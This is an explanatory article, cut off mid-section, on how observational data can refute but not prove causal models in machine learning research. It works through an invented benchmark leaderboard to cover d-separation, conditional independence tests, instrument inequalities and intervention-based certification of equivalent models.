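# Testing Causal Models Against Observational Data in Machine Learning

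## Causal claims from experiments nobody controlled

A causal model is a mathematical description of which things in a system affect which others, and of what would happen if someone changed one of them. Machine learning researchers rely on causal models whenever they explain a result, often without writing the model down. They might say that small weights help a network generalise to new data, that cleaner training text raises a benchmark score, or that longer prompts produce better code. Each of these is a claim about what a change would do. The direct way to check such a claim is to make the change, leave everything else alone and look at the outcome, but hardly anyone can afford to do this with the largest models. Training a frontier language model takes tens of thousands of GPUs, the processors that run neural networks. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validity Threats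 for Foundation Model Research* that the cost has pushed researchers towards cheaper substitutes. One substitute is to look for patterns across existing models.

Such patterns can sometimes refute a causal model, but they cannot prove one. In a refutation test, researchers work out something that must be true of the data if the model holds, and reject the model if it is false. The tools come from causal inference, a field that goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s. Computer science, econometrics, epidemiology and philosophy have since contributed to it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018).

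### An invented leaderboard

The following example uses an invented leaderboard of 1,000 language models, with numbers simple enough to check by hand.

Three things vary from model to model. B is 1 if the developer had a large compute budget and 0 if it had a small one, with probability 0.5 each. F is 1 if the developer filtered its training data, meaning that it removed duplicated or low-quality text before training. Filtering takes staff and processor time, so developers with large budgets do it with probability 0.8 and developers with small budgets with probability 0.2. The benchmark score is

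Y = 40 + 20B + noise,

where the noise averages zero and is unrelated to B and F. F is absent from the equation, so filtering does nothing to the score. The expected make-up of the leaderboard is as follows.

| | Large budget (B = 1) | Small budget (B = 0) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered (F = 1) | 400 models, average 60 | 100 models, average 40 | 56 |
| Unfiltered (F = 0) | 100 models, average 60 | 400 models, average 40 | 44 |

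If we look only at filtering and scores, filtered models average 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56 points and unfiltered ones average 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44. The 12-point gap comes entirely from budget. A large budget adds 20 points, and the share of large budgets is 0.6 higher among the filtered models, which gives 20 × 0.6 = 12. With a million models, the error bars would be tiny, but the gap would still be 12 points.

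### Graphs, equations and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram without cycles whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects. The graph for the leaderboard has two arrows, B → F and B → Y. The missing arrow from F to Y matters at least as much as these two, because leaving it out amounts to claiming that F has no direct effect on Y. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on the choice of variables. For example, budget might raise the score by paying for more training text. If the graph included the amount of text as a variable, two arrows would replace B → Y, one from budget to the amount of text and one from the amount of text to the score.

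A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, giving its value as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. For the leaderboard, one equation sets B by a coin flip, another gives F from B and noise, and the third is the equation for Y above. These look like ordinary regression equations. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) explains that they are structural because they also define what happens when someone removes or replaces one of them.

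That replacement is an intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes. This one is written do(F = 1). It replaces the equation for F with the constant F = 1 and leaves every other equation unchanged. On the graph, it removes the arrows that point into F. In practice, it would mean ordering every developer on the leaderboard to filter, whatever its budget. The order doesn't change the budgets, so half of them are still large and the average score is 40 + 20 × 0.5 = 50. Forbidding everyone to filter also gives an average of 50.

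The average treatment effect is the difference between two such averages:

E[Y | do(F = 1)] − E[Y | do(F = 0)] = 50 − 50 = 0.

The 12-point gap is a different quantity, E[Y | F = 1] − E[Y | F = 0], which compares models whose developers chose to filter with models whose developers chose not to. Much of the trouble with causal claims in machine learning comes from interpreting this kind of difference as an average treatment effect.

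If the leaderboard records budgets, anyone can recover the right answer without an intervention. Wang and colleagues give the standard formula: compare treated and untreated cases within each level of the confounder, then average the differences, weighting each by its level's share of the whole population. Here that gives 0.5 × (60 − 60) + 0.5 × (40 − 40) = 0. The formula requires both filtered and unfiltered models at each budget level, and "filtering" must mean the same thing throughout. If some developers remove duplicates while others delete everything a quality classifier rejects, F = 1 covers two treatments, and it is unclear which one's effect the estimate describes.

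### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Budget in this example is a confounder: it affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Calendar time is a real confounder in comparisons of language models. Newer model families need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score, which could be due to their training data as well as their architectures. König and colleagues point out that training data have changed over the same years, and that several studies suggest developers increasingly choose data resembling the benchmark tasks. The release date is therefore correlated with both the architecture and the score.

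Adjusting for confounders can make an apparent effect disappear. In *Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models*, Rodriguez-Cardenas, Garryyeva and colleagues (2026) studied whether richer prompts improve the code written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Before adjustment, larger prompts were associated with better code. The researchers then compared cases with similar code complexity, length and number of identifiers (names of variables and functions), since these could influence both the prompt and the generated code. They found no statistically significant effect of the prompts and concluded that the confounders had produced the correlation. This conclusion goes a little further than the result allows, because a non-significant estimate does not rule out a modest effect, and matching adjusts only for measured confounders.

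A mediator lies on the path from cause to outcome and carries some or all of the effect. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026), a study of how to evaluate language models from usage records, gives a clear example. A user picks a model, the model generates a text, and the text affects how well the user is served. The text is the mediator, and in the study's graph the choice of model affects the outcome only through it. The graph also has a hidden confounder, the user's state, which influences both the choice of model and the outcome. A user with a hard problem may pick the strongest model and still be disappointed, which makes the model look bad.

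Adjusting for a mediator as if it were a confounder removes the effect one wants to measure. Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2021) simulated this in *DoWhy*, a paper on a software library for causal analysis. The treatment acted on the outcome entirely through a third variable, and its true effect was 10. Adjusting for that variable gave an estimate of zero with a narrow confidence interval, and an analyst could not have detected the mistake from the numbers alone.

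A collider is a common effect of two variables, and it does no harm if left alone. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) notes that adjusting for a confounder helps to remove bias, while adjusting for a collider can create it. Suppose that developers publish a model only if it has a novel architecture or a high score. Then every published model with an ordinary architecture has a high score, so novelty looks harmful among published models even if it makes no difference. Using a data set of published models adjusts for publication, even if nobody intends it to. König and colleagues give an example from public leaderboards, where some companies test many variants in private and publish the best result. A high published score is then partly a sign that the company had the resources for many tries at a noisy test, and its training choices look better than they are.

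### Variables somebody set and variables somebody measured

In an observational experiment, the researcher studies runs, models or records and measures the supposed cause without setting it. A public leaderboard is entirely observational. Its compilers chose none of the architectures, budgets or data sets, and the developers chose them for reasons that may also affect the score. A leaderboard also tends to lack the variables a researcher would want to adjust for. Developers of proprietary models routinely keep even the number of parameters secret, and those who release their weights often do not say what was in the training data.

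In a controlled experiment, the researcher's procedure determines which runs get the treatment. A common form is the ablation, in which a researcher trains otherwise identical models with and without one ingredient. To test data filtering, a researcher would flip a coin for each training run, filter the data on heads, and record the scores. The coin flip removes the arrow from budget to filtering, and the 12-point gap disappears, apart from chance variation.

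Assigning treatment by coin flip makes the treated and untreated groups exchangeable, meaning that they would have had the same average outcome had they received the same treatment. The groups in the invented leaderboard are not exchangeable, because the filtered models would have averaged 56 and the unfiltered models 44 with or without filtering. On a real leaderboard, nobody could observe these hypothetical averages, because each model has only the training it actually received. König and colleagues therefore call exchangeability untestable from observational data alone, and find that the literature has largely ignored the issue even though there is good reason to think the assumption often fails.

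Hyperparameter sweeps are harder to classify. Hyperparameters are settings a researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate or the batch size (the number of examples the network processes before each update), and a sweep trains networks across many combinations of them. A sweep is a proper experiment for a claim about batch size. But researchers also use sweeps to support claims about quantities they only measure afterwards, such as sharpness (how steeply the training loss rises when the weights move slightly) and the weight norm (the overall size of the weights). Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 image classifiers while varying seven hyperparameters, then related over 40 such quantities to how well the networks generalised. They warn that a hyperparameter may change both the measured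 quantity and generalisation, with no causal link between the two. For a claim about sharpness, then, the sweep is observational and the hyperparameters are potential confounders. The researcher is still better placed than a reader of leaderboards, because she set these confounders herself and knows their exact values.

A researcher could try to set sharpness directly by adding a penalty for it to the training objective. But Jiang and colleagues note that the penalty may itself make optimisation harder, and that the training algorithm may already be limiting sharpness implicitly, in a way the researcher can't turn off. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) also lists intervening on the path of the weights during training as a possibility, but its own experiments vary hyperparameters and data.

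Some studies distinguish their correlational findings from causal ones. *The One-Word Census* (2026) put 96 prompts to 105 language models, eight times each, to measure how far the models converge on the same one-word answers. It describes its comparisons of training stages as correlational and proposes an experiment to test one suspected cause. Researchers would fine-tune an open model twice, once with and once without the synthetic examples that contain the most popular word, using LoRA, an inexpensive method that trains a small set of added weights. A small laboratory could run this experiment but not the equivalent one on a frontier model's pretraining data, so it matters what researchers can learn without intervening.

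### What a failed prediction counts against

Refutation as a method of science owes most to the philosopher Karl Popper. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that a scientific theory must entail predictions that observation could show to be false, and that passing a test never shows a theory to be true or even probable. The same reasoning applies to causal models. If a model is right, the data must meet some condition, so if the data don't meet it, something is wrong.

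If the leaderboard records budgets, it can be used to test a causal model. A researcher might believe that rich developers do better only because they can afford to filter. Her graph, B → F → Y, implies that budget makes no further difference once filtering is known. This is an implied independence, a statement of the form "X and Y are independent given Z" that follows from a causal graph. The filtered models should therefore average 56 whether their budgets were large or small, but they actually average 60 with large budgets and 40 with small ones. She can reject her model from these data without an intervention.

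To derive the prediction from the model, she also had to assume that the developers reported their budgets correctly, that all scores come from the same version of the benchmark, that publication did not distort the sample, and that 1,000 models are enough to tell a real difference from chance. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that a failed prediction in physics shows that at least one of a group of assumptions is false, but not which one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with two planets. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, they again kept the theory and postulated a planet called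 Vulcan, but Vulcan does not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

Popper accepted a new auxiliary assumption to rescue a theory if it led to new predictions that could fail. The researcher may suspect that developers misreported their budgets, provided she then checks the figures against, for example, records of processor time. If she only says that budgets are hard to measure and keeps her causal graph, the graph can no longer be tested.

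When the condition does hold, the test has not ruled the model out, but it has not confirmed it either. The true graph of the leaderboard, F ← B → Y, implies that filtered and unfiltered models with the same budget have the same average score, and they do (60 at one budget and 40 at the other). Now suppose instead that a developer decides about filtering first, and that a clean data set then leads investors to pay for a larger training run. The graph becomes F → B → Y, and budget is a mediator rather than a confounder. With suitable probabilities this model generates exactly the same table, so it passes every test on these three columns that the true model passes. Yet on this graph requiring developers to filter would raise the average score from 44 to 56, an average treatment effect of 12, while the effect on the true graph is 0. Models that fit the same observational data equally well but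 may differ in their predictions about interventions are called observationally equivalent. Choosing between them requires knowledge from outside the table, such as the dates on which developers fixed their budgets.

Cross-validation does not settle whether filtering causes the 12-point gap. It fits a predictor on one part of the data and measures its error on the part left out, which is a very good way to expose patterns that exist only by accident in one sample. The gap would pass this test every time, because the held-out models come from the same distribution, in which rich developers filter and poor ones mostly do not. Predicting 56 for filtered models and 44 for unfiltered ones gives an expected squared error of 64 on held-out models, plus the variance of the noise, while predicting 50 for every model gives 100 plus the same variance.

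An intervention changes that distribution. If a coin decides who filters, the first predictor's error rises to 136 plus noise, which is worse than guessing 50 for everyone. Adding variables would help here, because a predictor given each budget would learn to ignore filtering, but it doesn't help in general. In the simulation by Sharma and colleagues, a predictor given the mediator would learn to ignore the treatment, even though the treatment had a real effect of 10. They stress that causal estimates have no equivalent of cross-validation, a single procedure that validates the final result. Their library instead checks conditions that the assumptions imply and discards the models that fail.

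Loftus (2024) argues in *Position* for wider use of causal models in machine learning, and counts this exposure to failure as an advantage. A causal model makes more claims than a predictive one, so there are more ways to show that it is wrong. If an experiment changes X and finds no change in Y, it refutes the model X → Y but not the claim that X predicts Y in the data people already have. On the invented leaderboard, a coin-flip trial would refute the causal claim about filtering, but guessing 56 for filtered models and 44 for the rest would still predict new entries as well as before.

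## Testing the independences a causal graph implies

One implied independence was enough to reject B → F → Y on the invented leaderboard, and it was easy to spot. A graph with forty variables can imply hundreds of independences, many of which are not obvious. The d-separation rule identifies them by checking the paths between each pair of variables.

### Paths that carry a dependence

A path is any route from one variable to another along the arrows, regardless of their direction. A path is active if it can make the variables at its two ends dependent, and blocked otherwise. Whether a path is active depends on the variables in between and on which of them the analyst conditions on. Conditioning on a variable means comparing only cases that share the same value of it.

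In the chain B → F → Y, budget and score are dependent because budget affects filtering and filtering affects the score. Conditioning on F, for example by comparing only models that all filtered, blocks the path because budget affects the score only through filtering. In the fork F ← B → Y, filtering and score are dependent because budget affects both, and conditioning on B blocks the path. In the example of published models, publication is a collider, so the path novelty → publication ← score is blocked until someone conditions on publication or on one of its effects, such as the number of citations.

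Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) give the general definition of d-separation in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*. A path is active given a set of variables Z if every collider on it is in Z or has a descendant in Z, and no other variable between its ends is in Z. Two variables are d-separated given Z if no path between them is active, and the graph then implies that they are independent given Z.

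In a more detailed graph of the leaderboard, budget (B) affects filtering (F) and the amount of training text (T), filtering affects the quality of the text (Q), and quality and amount affect the score (Y). Two paths connect F and T. The path F ← B → T is a fork, so conditioning on B blocks it. The path F → Q → Y ← T has a collider at Y, so it is blocked unless we condition on Y. The graph therefore implies that F and T are independent given B, but not that they are independent given B and Y. An analyst who looked only at high-scoring models could find F and T dependent even at a fixed budget, and should not reject the graph for that reason.

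### From a graph to a list of tests

The local Markov condition produces a list of independences without a search through the paths. It states that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. The parents are the variable's direct causes, and the non-descendants are all the variables it does not affect, directly or indirectly. For the five-variable graph, the condition gives:

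- F is independent of T given B.
- T is independent of F and Q given B.
- Q is independent of B and T given F.
- Y is independent of B and F given Q and T.

Budget adds nothing to the list because it affects every other variable. The list contains six statements about the five pairs of variables that no arrow joins, counting pair by pair and leaving out one repetition. Every other independence that d-separation would find follows from these six.

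*Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which the analyst lists the independences, tests each one on the data and counts the failures. The software package dagitty automates this. Each failure concerns a particular missing arrow, so it is more informative than a poor overall fit, but it has several possible explanations. The arrow may really exist, a hidden confounder may affect both variables (the local Markov condition assumes that the graph includes every common cause), or the test may have wrongly rejected a true independence.

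### Four graphs for one leaderboard

Suppose the noise in the leaderboard's scores has a standard deviation of 10 points. Among the 500 filtered models, the 400 with large budgets average 20 points more than the 100 with small ones. The standard error of that difference is 10 × √(1/400 + 1/100), or about 1.1 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The expected difference between filtered and unfiltered models with the same budget is zero.

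| Graph | Implied independence | Result | Effect of filtering if the graph is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| B → F → Y | B and Y, given F | Rejected (60 against 40) | 12 |
| F ← B → Y | F and Y, given B | Survives | 0 |
| F → B → Y | F and Y, given B | Survives | 12 |
| B → F, B → Y and F → Y | None | Cannot be rejected | 0 |

The graph Y → B → F, in which good scores attract money and money pays for filtering, is observationally equivalent to the two graphs in the middle rows that the data did not reject. The graph F → B ← Y is not equivalent to them, because budget is a collider in it. It implies that filtering and scores are independent without conditioning on budget, and the 12-point gap contradicts this. In general, two graphs imply the same independences if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not directly connected.

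The graph with all three arrows survives because it is consistent with any observational data. Pearl (2013) notes in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, first published in 1995, that no observational data can refute a graph in which an arrow joins every pair of variables. A researcher can therefore protect almost any graph from refutation by adding arrows, and its survival is then no evidence that it is correct.

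Dates help a great deal in choosing between graphs. Suppose funding records show that developers fixed their budgets before they decided about filtering, and that the scores came last. This excludes F → B → Y and Y → B → F. Of the graphs that fit, only F ← B → Y and the one with all three arrows remain, and both put the effect of filtering at 0. If the time order of all the variables is known, no two different graphs are equivalent, because equivalent graphs join the same pairs and the order fixes the direction of every arrow. Programs that learn graphs from data can use such knowledge, which Averin and colleagues describe as a list of forbidden arrows. Time order does not exclude hidden confounders, though, and a hidden common cause of filtering and the score could happen to cancel a real effect of filtering.

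If the leaderboard leaves out the budgets, F and Y are the only variables left, and they are dependent. F → Y and F ← hidden budget → Y both fit the data, and there is no independence left to test. *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (Zhu, Amruth and colleagues, 2026) defines the observational equivalence class as the set of structural models that agree with a given graph and reproduce the observed distribution. The data can narrow an effect no further than the range of values it takes across this set.

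We can compute that range for the leaderboard without budgets if scores run from 0 to 100. Half the models used filtering and averaged 56. The other half could have averaged anything from 0 to 100 with filtering, so the average under do(F = 1) lies between 0.5 × 56 = 28 and 28 + 50 = 78. By the same argument, the average under do(F = 0) lies between 22 and 72. The effect of filtering therefore lies between 28 − 72 = −44 and 78 − 22 = 56 points.

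### Three tests for continuous data

Testing is simple when the analyst conditions on a variable with few values, such as whether the budget is large or small. She runs an ordinary independence test at each value and combines the results. But machine learning researchers often need to condition on continuous quantities such as compute or the weight norm, and hardly any two models share the same value. The test then has to use models with similar values, usually through a regression.

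Partial correlation is the oldest and fastest method. The analyst fits one straight line predicting X from Z and another predicting Y from Z, and correlates what is left over, the residuals. To decide whether the resulting correlation r is too large to be chance, she computes

√(n − k − 3) × ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

where n is the number of cases and k the number of variables in Z. If its size exceeds 1.96, she rejects independence at the 5 per cent level. On the leaderboard, the partial correlation of budget and score given filtering is about 0.62, and the formula gives about 23. For filtering and score given budget, the expected partial correlation is zero.

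Zero partial correlation is equivalent to conditional independence if the variables are jointly normal, but not in general. If scores peak at a middling learning rate and fall off equally on both sides, the correlation is zero even though the learning rate affects the scores. A partial correlation test can also reject independences that hold. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) gives an example in which X and Y are each Z multiplied by separate normal noise. X and Y are independent given Z, but both spreads grow with the size of Z, and a nominal 5 per cent test rejects independence about 26 per cent of the time in large samples.

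The generalised covariance measure (GCM), which Shah and Peters propose in the same paper, corrects this and also allows curves. The analyst predicts X from Z and Y from Z with any regression method she likes, including a neural network. She multiplies the two residuals for each case to get a product Rᵢ, and computes

T = √n × (mean of the Rᵢ) / (standard deviation of the Rᵢ).

If X and Y are independent given Z and the regressions are accurate enough, T follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. The regressions are accurate enough if the product of their mean squared prediction errors shrinks faster than 1/n. This requirement is fairly mild, because a good regression for X can make up for a mediocre one for Y.

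The GCM averages the covariance over Z, so it misses dependences that cancel. Suppose that filtering raises scores by 5 points at small budgets and lowers them by 5 points at large ones. If the covariance of filtering and score is 0.8 at small budgets and −0.8 at large ones, and the average is zero, the GCM does not detect the effect, however many models there are. Comparing the scores of filtered and unfiltered models separately at each budget would reveal it.

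*Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery* (Zhang, Peters and colleagues, 2012) presents a test, the KCI, for a much wider range of dependences. It builds on a theorem that X and Y are independent given Z exactly when no function of X and Z correlates with any function of Y and Z once the part that Z predicts is removed from both. A kernel, a formula for the similarity of two data points, lets the test cover a very large family of these functions at once. The test computes a table of similarities between all pairs of cases for X and another for Y, uses regression to remove from each what Z predicts, and measures how closely the two tables still match. The running time grows with the cube of the number of cases, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times as long.

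*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the GCM is nearly a special case of the KCI with very simple kernels. In one of its simulations, the dependence between two variables changes sign as the third variable varies, and the GCM cannot detect it. The KCI can, provided its kernel for the third variable varies on about the same scale as the dependence does.

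### Why no test works for every distribution

Shah and Peters proved that no conditional independence test is both valid for every continuous distribution and useful. If, at some sample size, a test's false rejection rate is at most 5 per cent for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z, then its power is at most 5 per cent against every continuous distribution in which they are dependent given Z. The test is therefore no better at detecting dependence than rejecting independence at random 5 per cent of the time.

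The proof encodes X in Z. Suppose that X and Y are dependent given Z, and that a test usually rejects independence. X can be rounded to a finite number of digits, and those digits can be written at the far end of Z's own digits, where they change Z too little to notice. The new Z reveals X almost exactly. After a small technical adjustment, X and Y are independent given Z, because Y gives no further information about X once Z is known. The data look practically the same as before, so the test still usually rejects independence, but it is now wrong to do so. A test that rarely makes this error must therefore also rarely reject independence when X and Y are dependent given Z.

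The theorem does not apply to the leaderboard test because budget has only two values there. If the leaderboard gave budgets in dollars, the theorem would apply, and the analyst would have to assume something about how filtering and scores vary with budget, for example that they change smoothly. If the conditional independence then failed, the fault could lie in the graph or in that assumption. Duhem's point about physics holds here because the theorem shows that a valid test has no power without an auxiliary assumption.

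In practice, the trouble comes from errors in estimating what Z predicts. Suppose that filtering and scores both rise with the logarithm of the budget, but an analyst fits straight lines to the budget in dollars. Both lines miss in the same places, so the residuals correlate and the test may reject a correct graph. According to He and colleagues, such errors are the main cause of false rejections by the KCI. In two of their simulations, it rejected true independences 21 and 10 per cent of the time, well above the usual 5. Adjusting the kernel to maximize power can make this worse, because the adjustment may pick up the regression errors instead of a real dependence.

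Adding test data does not solve the problem unless the regressions also improve. If the regression errors stay the same while the number of test cases grows, the KCI eventually rejects a true independence almost every time. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026), which develops a test for data that arrive over time, similarly finds that accurate regressions can limit the excess of false rejections over a finite period. Shah and Peters mention one complete solution, which is to know the distribution of X given Z. Researchers know this distribution if they set X themselves, but people reading leaderboards almost never know it.

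### Small samples, long lists and cancelling effects

A test often fails to reject a wrong graph because there are too few data. Suppose that filtering adds 2 points at either budget, so F ← B → Y is wrong. With 1,000 models, the standard error of the estimated effect is about 0.8 points, and a test at the 5 per cent level rejects the graph about 72 per cent of the time. With 100 models, the standard error is 2.5 points, and the test rejects the graph only about 13 per cent of the time.

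Conditioning on more variables also reduces the test's power. Averin and colleagues point out that each added variable reduces the effective sample size in the formula for partial correlation, and that the loss is much worse for categorical data. Ten yes-or-no variables divide the data into 1,024 groups, which is more than the number of models on the leaderboard.

With many tests, some fail by chance. If 20 independent tests are each run at the 5 per cent level, the chance that at least one rejects a correct graph is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Dividing the level by the number of tests brings this chance back below 5 per cent but reduces power. With 1,000 models, the power to detect the 2-point effect drops from 72 to about 31 per cent.

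Real lists can be much longer than 20. One of the graphs that Eulig and colleagues tested describes delays in a cloud computing system, with 39 services and 40 arrows. No arrow joins the other 701 pairs of services, so the graph implies at least 701 independences to test. About 35 of these would fail by chance at the 5 per cent level even if the graph were perfect. In the study, 22 per cent of the tests failed, although the researchers had good reason to believe the graph. It is difficult to decide how many failures are enough to reject a whole graph. A related problem arises when a program learns the graph from the tests. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (2026) uses the number of true independences that the tests wrongly reject to derive a limit on the errors in the learned graph.

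Real effects can also cancel. Suppose that filtering raises the score by 6 points by improving the text and lowers it by 6 points by leaving less text. Filtering and the score are then independent on average, and a graph with no path between them passes the test. Faithfulness is the assumption that rules this out, by requiring every independence in the data to follow from d-separation in the true graph. Exact cancellation would be a strange coincidence in nature, but it is less surprising in systems that engineers have tuned. For example, a developer might keep filtering until the gain from cleaner text no longer exceeds the loss from having less of it, which brings the two effects close to balance.

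Researchers can refute a graph by testing its implied independences without assuming faithfulness. Cancellation between paths can only create independences, so it can let a wrong graph pass but cannot make a correct one fail. Some researchers also reject a graph when a dependence they expected from an arrow is missing, and this does require assuming faithfulness. Eulig and colleagues describe a study of rodents in spaceflight that used both checks.

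### Constraints that survive hidden variables

A causal graph with a hidden confounder can be testable even if it implies no independences among the measured variables. Suppose a foundation awards vouchers for data filtering (F) by lottery. Some winners don't use them, and some losers filter anyway. A hidden factor, such as team skill, affects both who filters and who passes the benchmark. If the lottery was fair and the voucher affects the result only through filtering, the voucher is an instrument for the effect of filtering. The graph is voucher → F → pass, with the hidden factor pointing into both F and pass. It implies no independences among the three measured variables.

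Pearl derived an inequality that the data must nevertheless satisfy. With yes-or-no variables it gives four conditions, one of which is

P(unfiltered and fails | no voucher) + P(unfiltered and passes | voucher) ≤ 1.

To see why, we can divide developers into types by what they would do with and without a voucher, and by how their model would perform with and without filtering. Types that count towards the first probability would fail if unfiltered, while those that count towards the second would pass if unfiltered, so no type counts towards both. A fair lottery gives the two groups the same mix of types, so the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The other three conditions swap passing with failing, unfiltered with filtered, or both.

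These invented results violate it:

| | No voucher | Voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, fails | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Unfiltered, passes | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Filtered, fails | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Filtered, passes | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The sum is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. If the lottery was fair, at least 20 per cent of developers would leave their data unfiltered with or without the voucher, yet would pass only with it. The voucher must have helped them in some way other than through filtering, perhaps because they spent it on more processor time. If it could not have helped in any other way, the lottery was not fair. Either way, no hidden factor, however strong, can reconcile the model with these figures.

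The inequality detects only large violations. It becomes stricter if no developer would filter without a voucher but refuse to filter with one. Then the voucher can't increase the share of developers who leave their data unfiltered and pass, so even a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 would be a violation. No such test is possible if the treatment is continuous, such as the percentage of text removed. Pearl conjectured that any data would then fit the instrument model, and *Non-testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables* (2018) proved it.

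Other constraints also hold when some variables are hidden. A Verma constraint is an independence that appears only after reweighting the data to mimic an intervention on one of the variables. *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints* (2022) uses such constraints to test models in which a measured mediator carries the whole effect of treatment on outcome while a hidden confounder affects both. Tetrad constraints apply when several measurements share one hidden cause. If a single general ability raises scores on four benchmarks linearly, and nothing else connects the scores, their correlations must satisfy r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃.

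### Separating equivalent models with a few interventions

*Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) tests a graph with a single abnormal case. The test assumes that something has disturbed one known variable, and that every other variable still responds to its direct causes in the usual way. Suppose one developer receives a freak grant, many times the usual budget. According to F → B → Y, budget has no effect on filtering, so the developer's filtering effort should be ordinary. If the effort is instead one that only one developer in 10,000 normally makes, and the score is unremarkable for the budget, the test combines the two results into a p-value of about 0.0002 and rejects the graph. It does not reject F ← B → Y if the effort is typical of developers that rich. The two graphs imply the same independences, but the grant acts like an intervention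 that a researcher could not afford to make, and the graphs predict different effects from it.

When researchers can intervene deliberately, they can look for the smallest number of interventions that is enough. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) begin by proving a limit on what anyone can learn without interventions. On the leaderboard, the two surviving graphs predict average scores of 50 and 56 if every developer has to filter. Any single estimate is therefore at least 3 points off under at least one of the graphs, and more observational data cannot help. The theorem generalises this to any method that learns only from observations.

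Khanzadeh and colleagues start with all the candidate models that fit the observations. They find a low-cost intervention for which two of the models predict different results, carry it out on the real system and discard the models that predicted the wrong result. They repeat this until the remaining models predict the same result for every intervention within a cost limit. If the true model was among the candidates, the remaining models all match its predictions for these interventions, including those nobody ran. Khanzadeh and colleagues call this guarantee a certificate, though it does not identify which remaining model is the true one.

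The researchers tried it on image classifiers, which are easy to intervene on. Each image shows three handwritten digits, coloured on a scale from green to red. If the first digit is below 5, it selects the left of the other two digits; otherwise, it selects the right. The correct answer is 1 if the selected digit is at least 5. In the observed images, large digits were reddish and small ones greenish, so a network could get every answer right by using either shapes or colours. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers changed a single digit or its colour, the networks' answers differed from those given by the shape rule 26 per cent of the time, because the networks had learned to rely on colours. Giving one training digit in ten a random colour reduced this to 3 per cent.

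The researchers then audited 18 specially built networks on ten images each, using candidate models of how each network might combine shape and colour. The procedure needed 13.6 interventions per image on average, and choosing them at random needed about eight times as many for the same guarantee. For 96 per cent of the images, the candidates included the true description, and every certificate held when the researchers checked it against all the permitted interventions. For the other images, 12 per cent of the certificates were wrong.

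For three of the networks, every candidate model was wrong. The candidates all assumed that one internal unit carried the network's reading of the first digit, but these networks used a separate route that bypassed the unit. As long as the researchers changed only the images, the certificates were correct. When they could also set the unit directly, 97 per cent of the runs at the higher cost limit ended with a false certificate. The procedure looks only for disagreements between candidates, so it was not designed to catch the wrong prediction they all made about the unit. Running twenty random interventions afterwards exposed 69 per cent of the false certificates. Choosing every intervention at random from the start is very wasteful when the candidates include the truth, but here it showed in 97 per cent of runs that none of them was right.

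## How many failed independences should reject a graph

Eulig and colleagues also tested two graphs that specialists largely agree on, and both failed some of their independence tests, as the trusted cloud computing graph did. One shows how 11 proteins and related molecules affect each other in human immune cells, and 8 per cent of its tests failed. The other connects six properties of cars, and half of its tests failed. About 5 per cent would fail by chance alone.

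The car graph may well be wrong, but correct graphs can also fail many tests. Eulig and colleagues generated datasets of 400 cases from known random graphs and used the KCI to test the independences those graphs imply. The share of failures rose with the size of the graph and reached 20 per cent in some settings, even after the usual corrections for multiple testing. Those corrections assume that each test's false rejection rate is no higher than its nominal rate, but conditional independence tests often exceed it.

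### One p-value for the whole list

A simple way to judge a whole graph is to combine the p-values of its tests. Marchetti, in *shipley.test {ggm}*, the manual page for a function in the statistical language R, describes a test of this kind that Shipley proposed in 2000. Its statistic is

C = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ),

where the p-values come from k independence tests, one for each pair of variables that no arrow joins. If the graph is correct, the p-values are independent of each other and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and C follows a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. C is then 2k on average, and a much larger value counts against the graph.

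The null hypothesis is that every implied independence holds, which is what a researcher wants to test, but small errors in the individual tests add up. Suppose that imperfect regressions make each term 10 per cent too large on average. With ten missing arrows, C would be about 22 instead of 20, and the p-value would be 0.34, too high to reject the graph. With 700 missing arrows, about as many as in the cloud graph, C would be about 1,540 instead of 1,400, and the p-value would be 0.005, so the researcher would reject a correct graph.

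### Shuffling the variable names

Eulig and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the graph with scrambled versions of itself. They count how many of its implied independences fail. Then they leave the arrows where they are, shuffle the names of the variables, and count the failures of the shuffled graph on the same data. They repeat this many times, and the p-value is

p = share of shuffled graphs with no more failures than the original.

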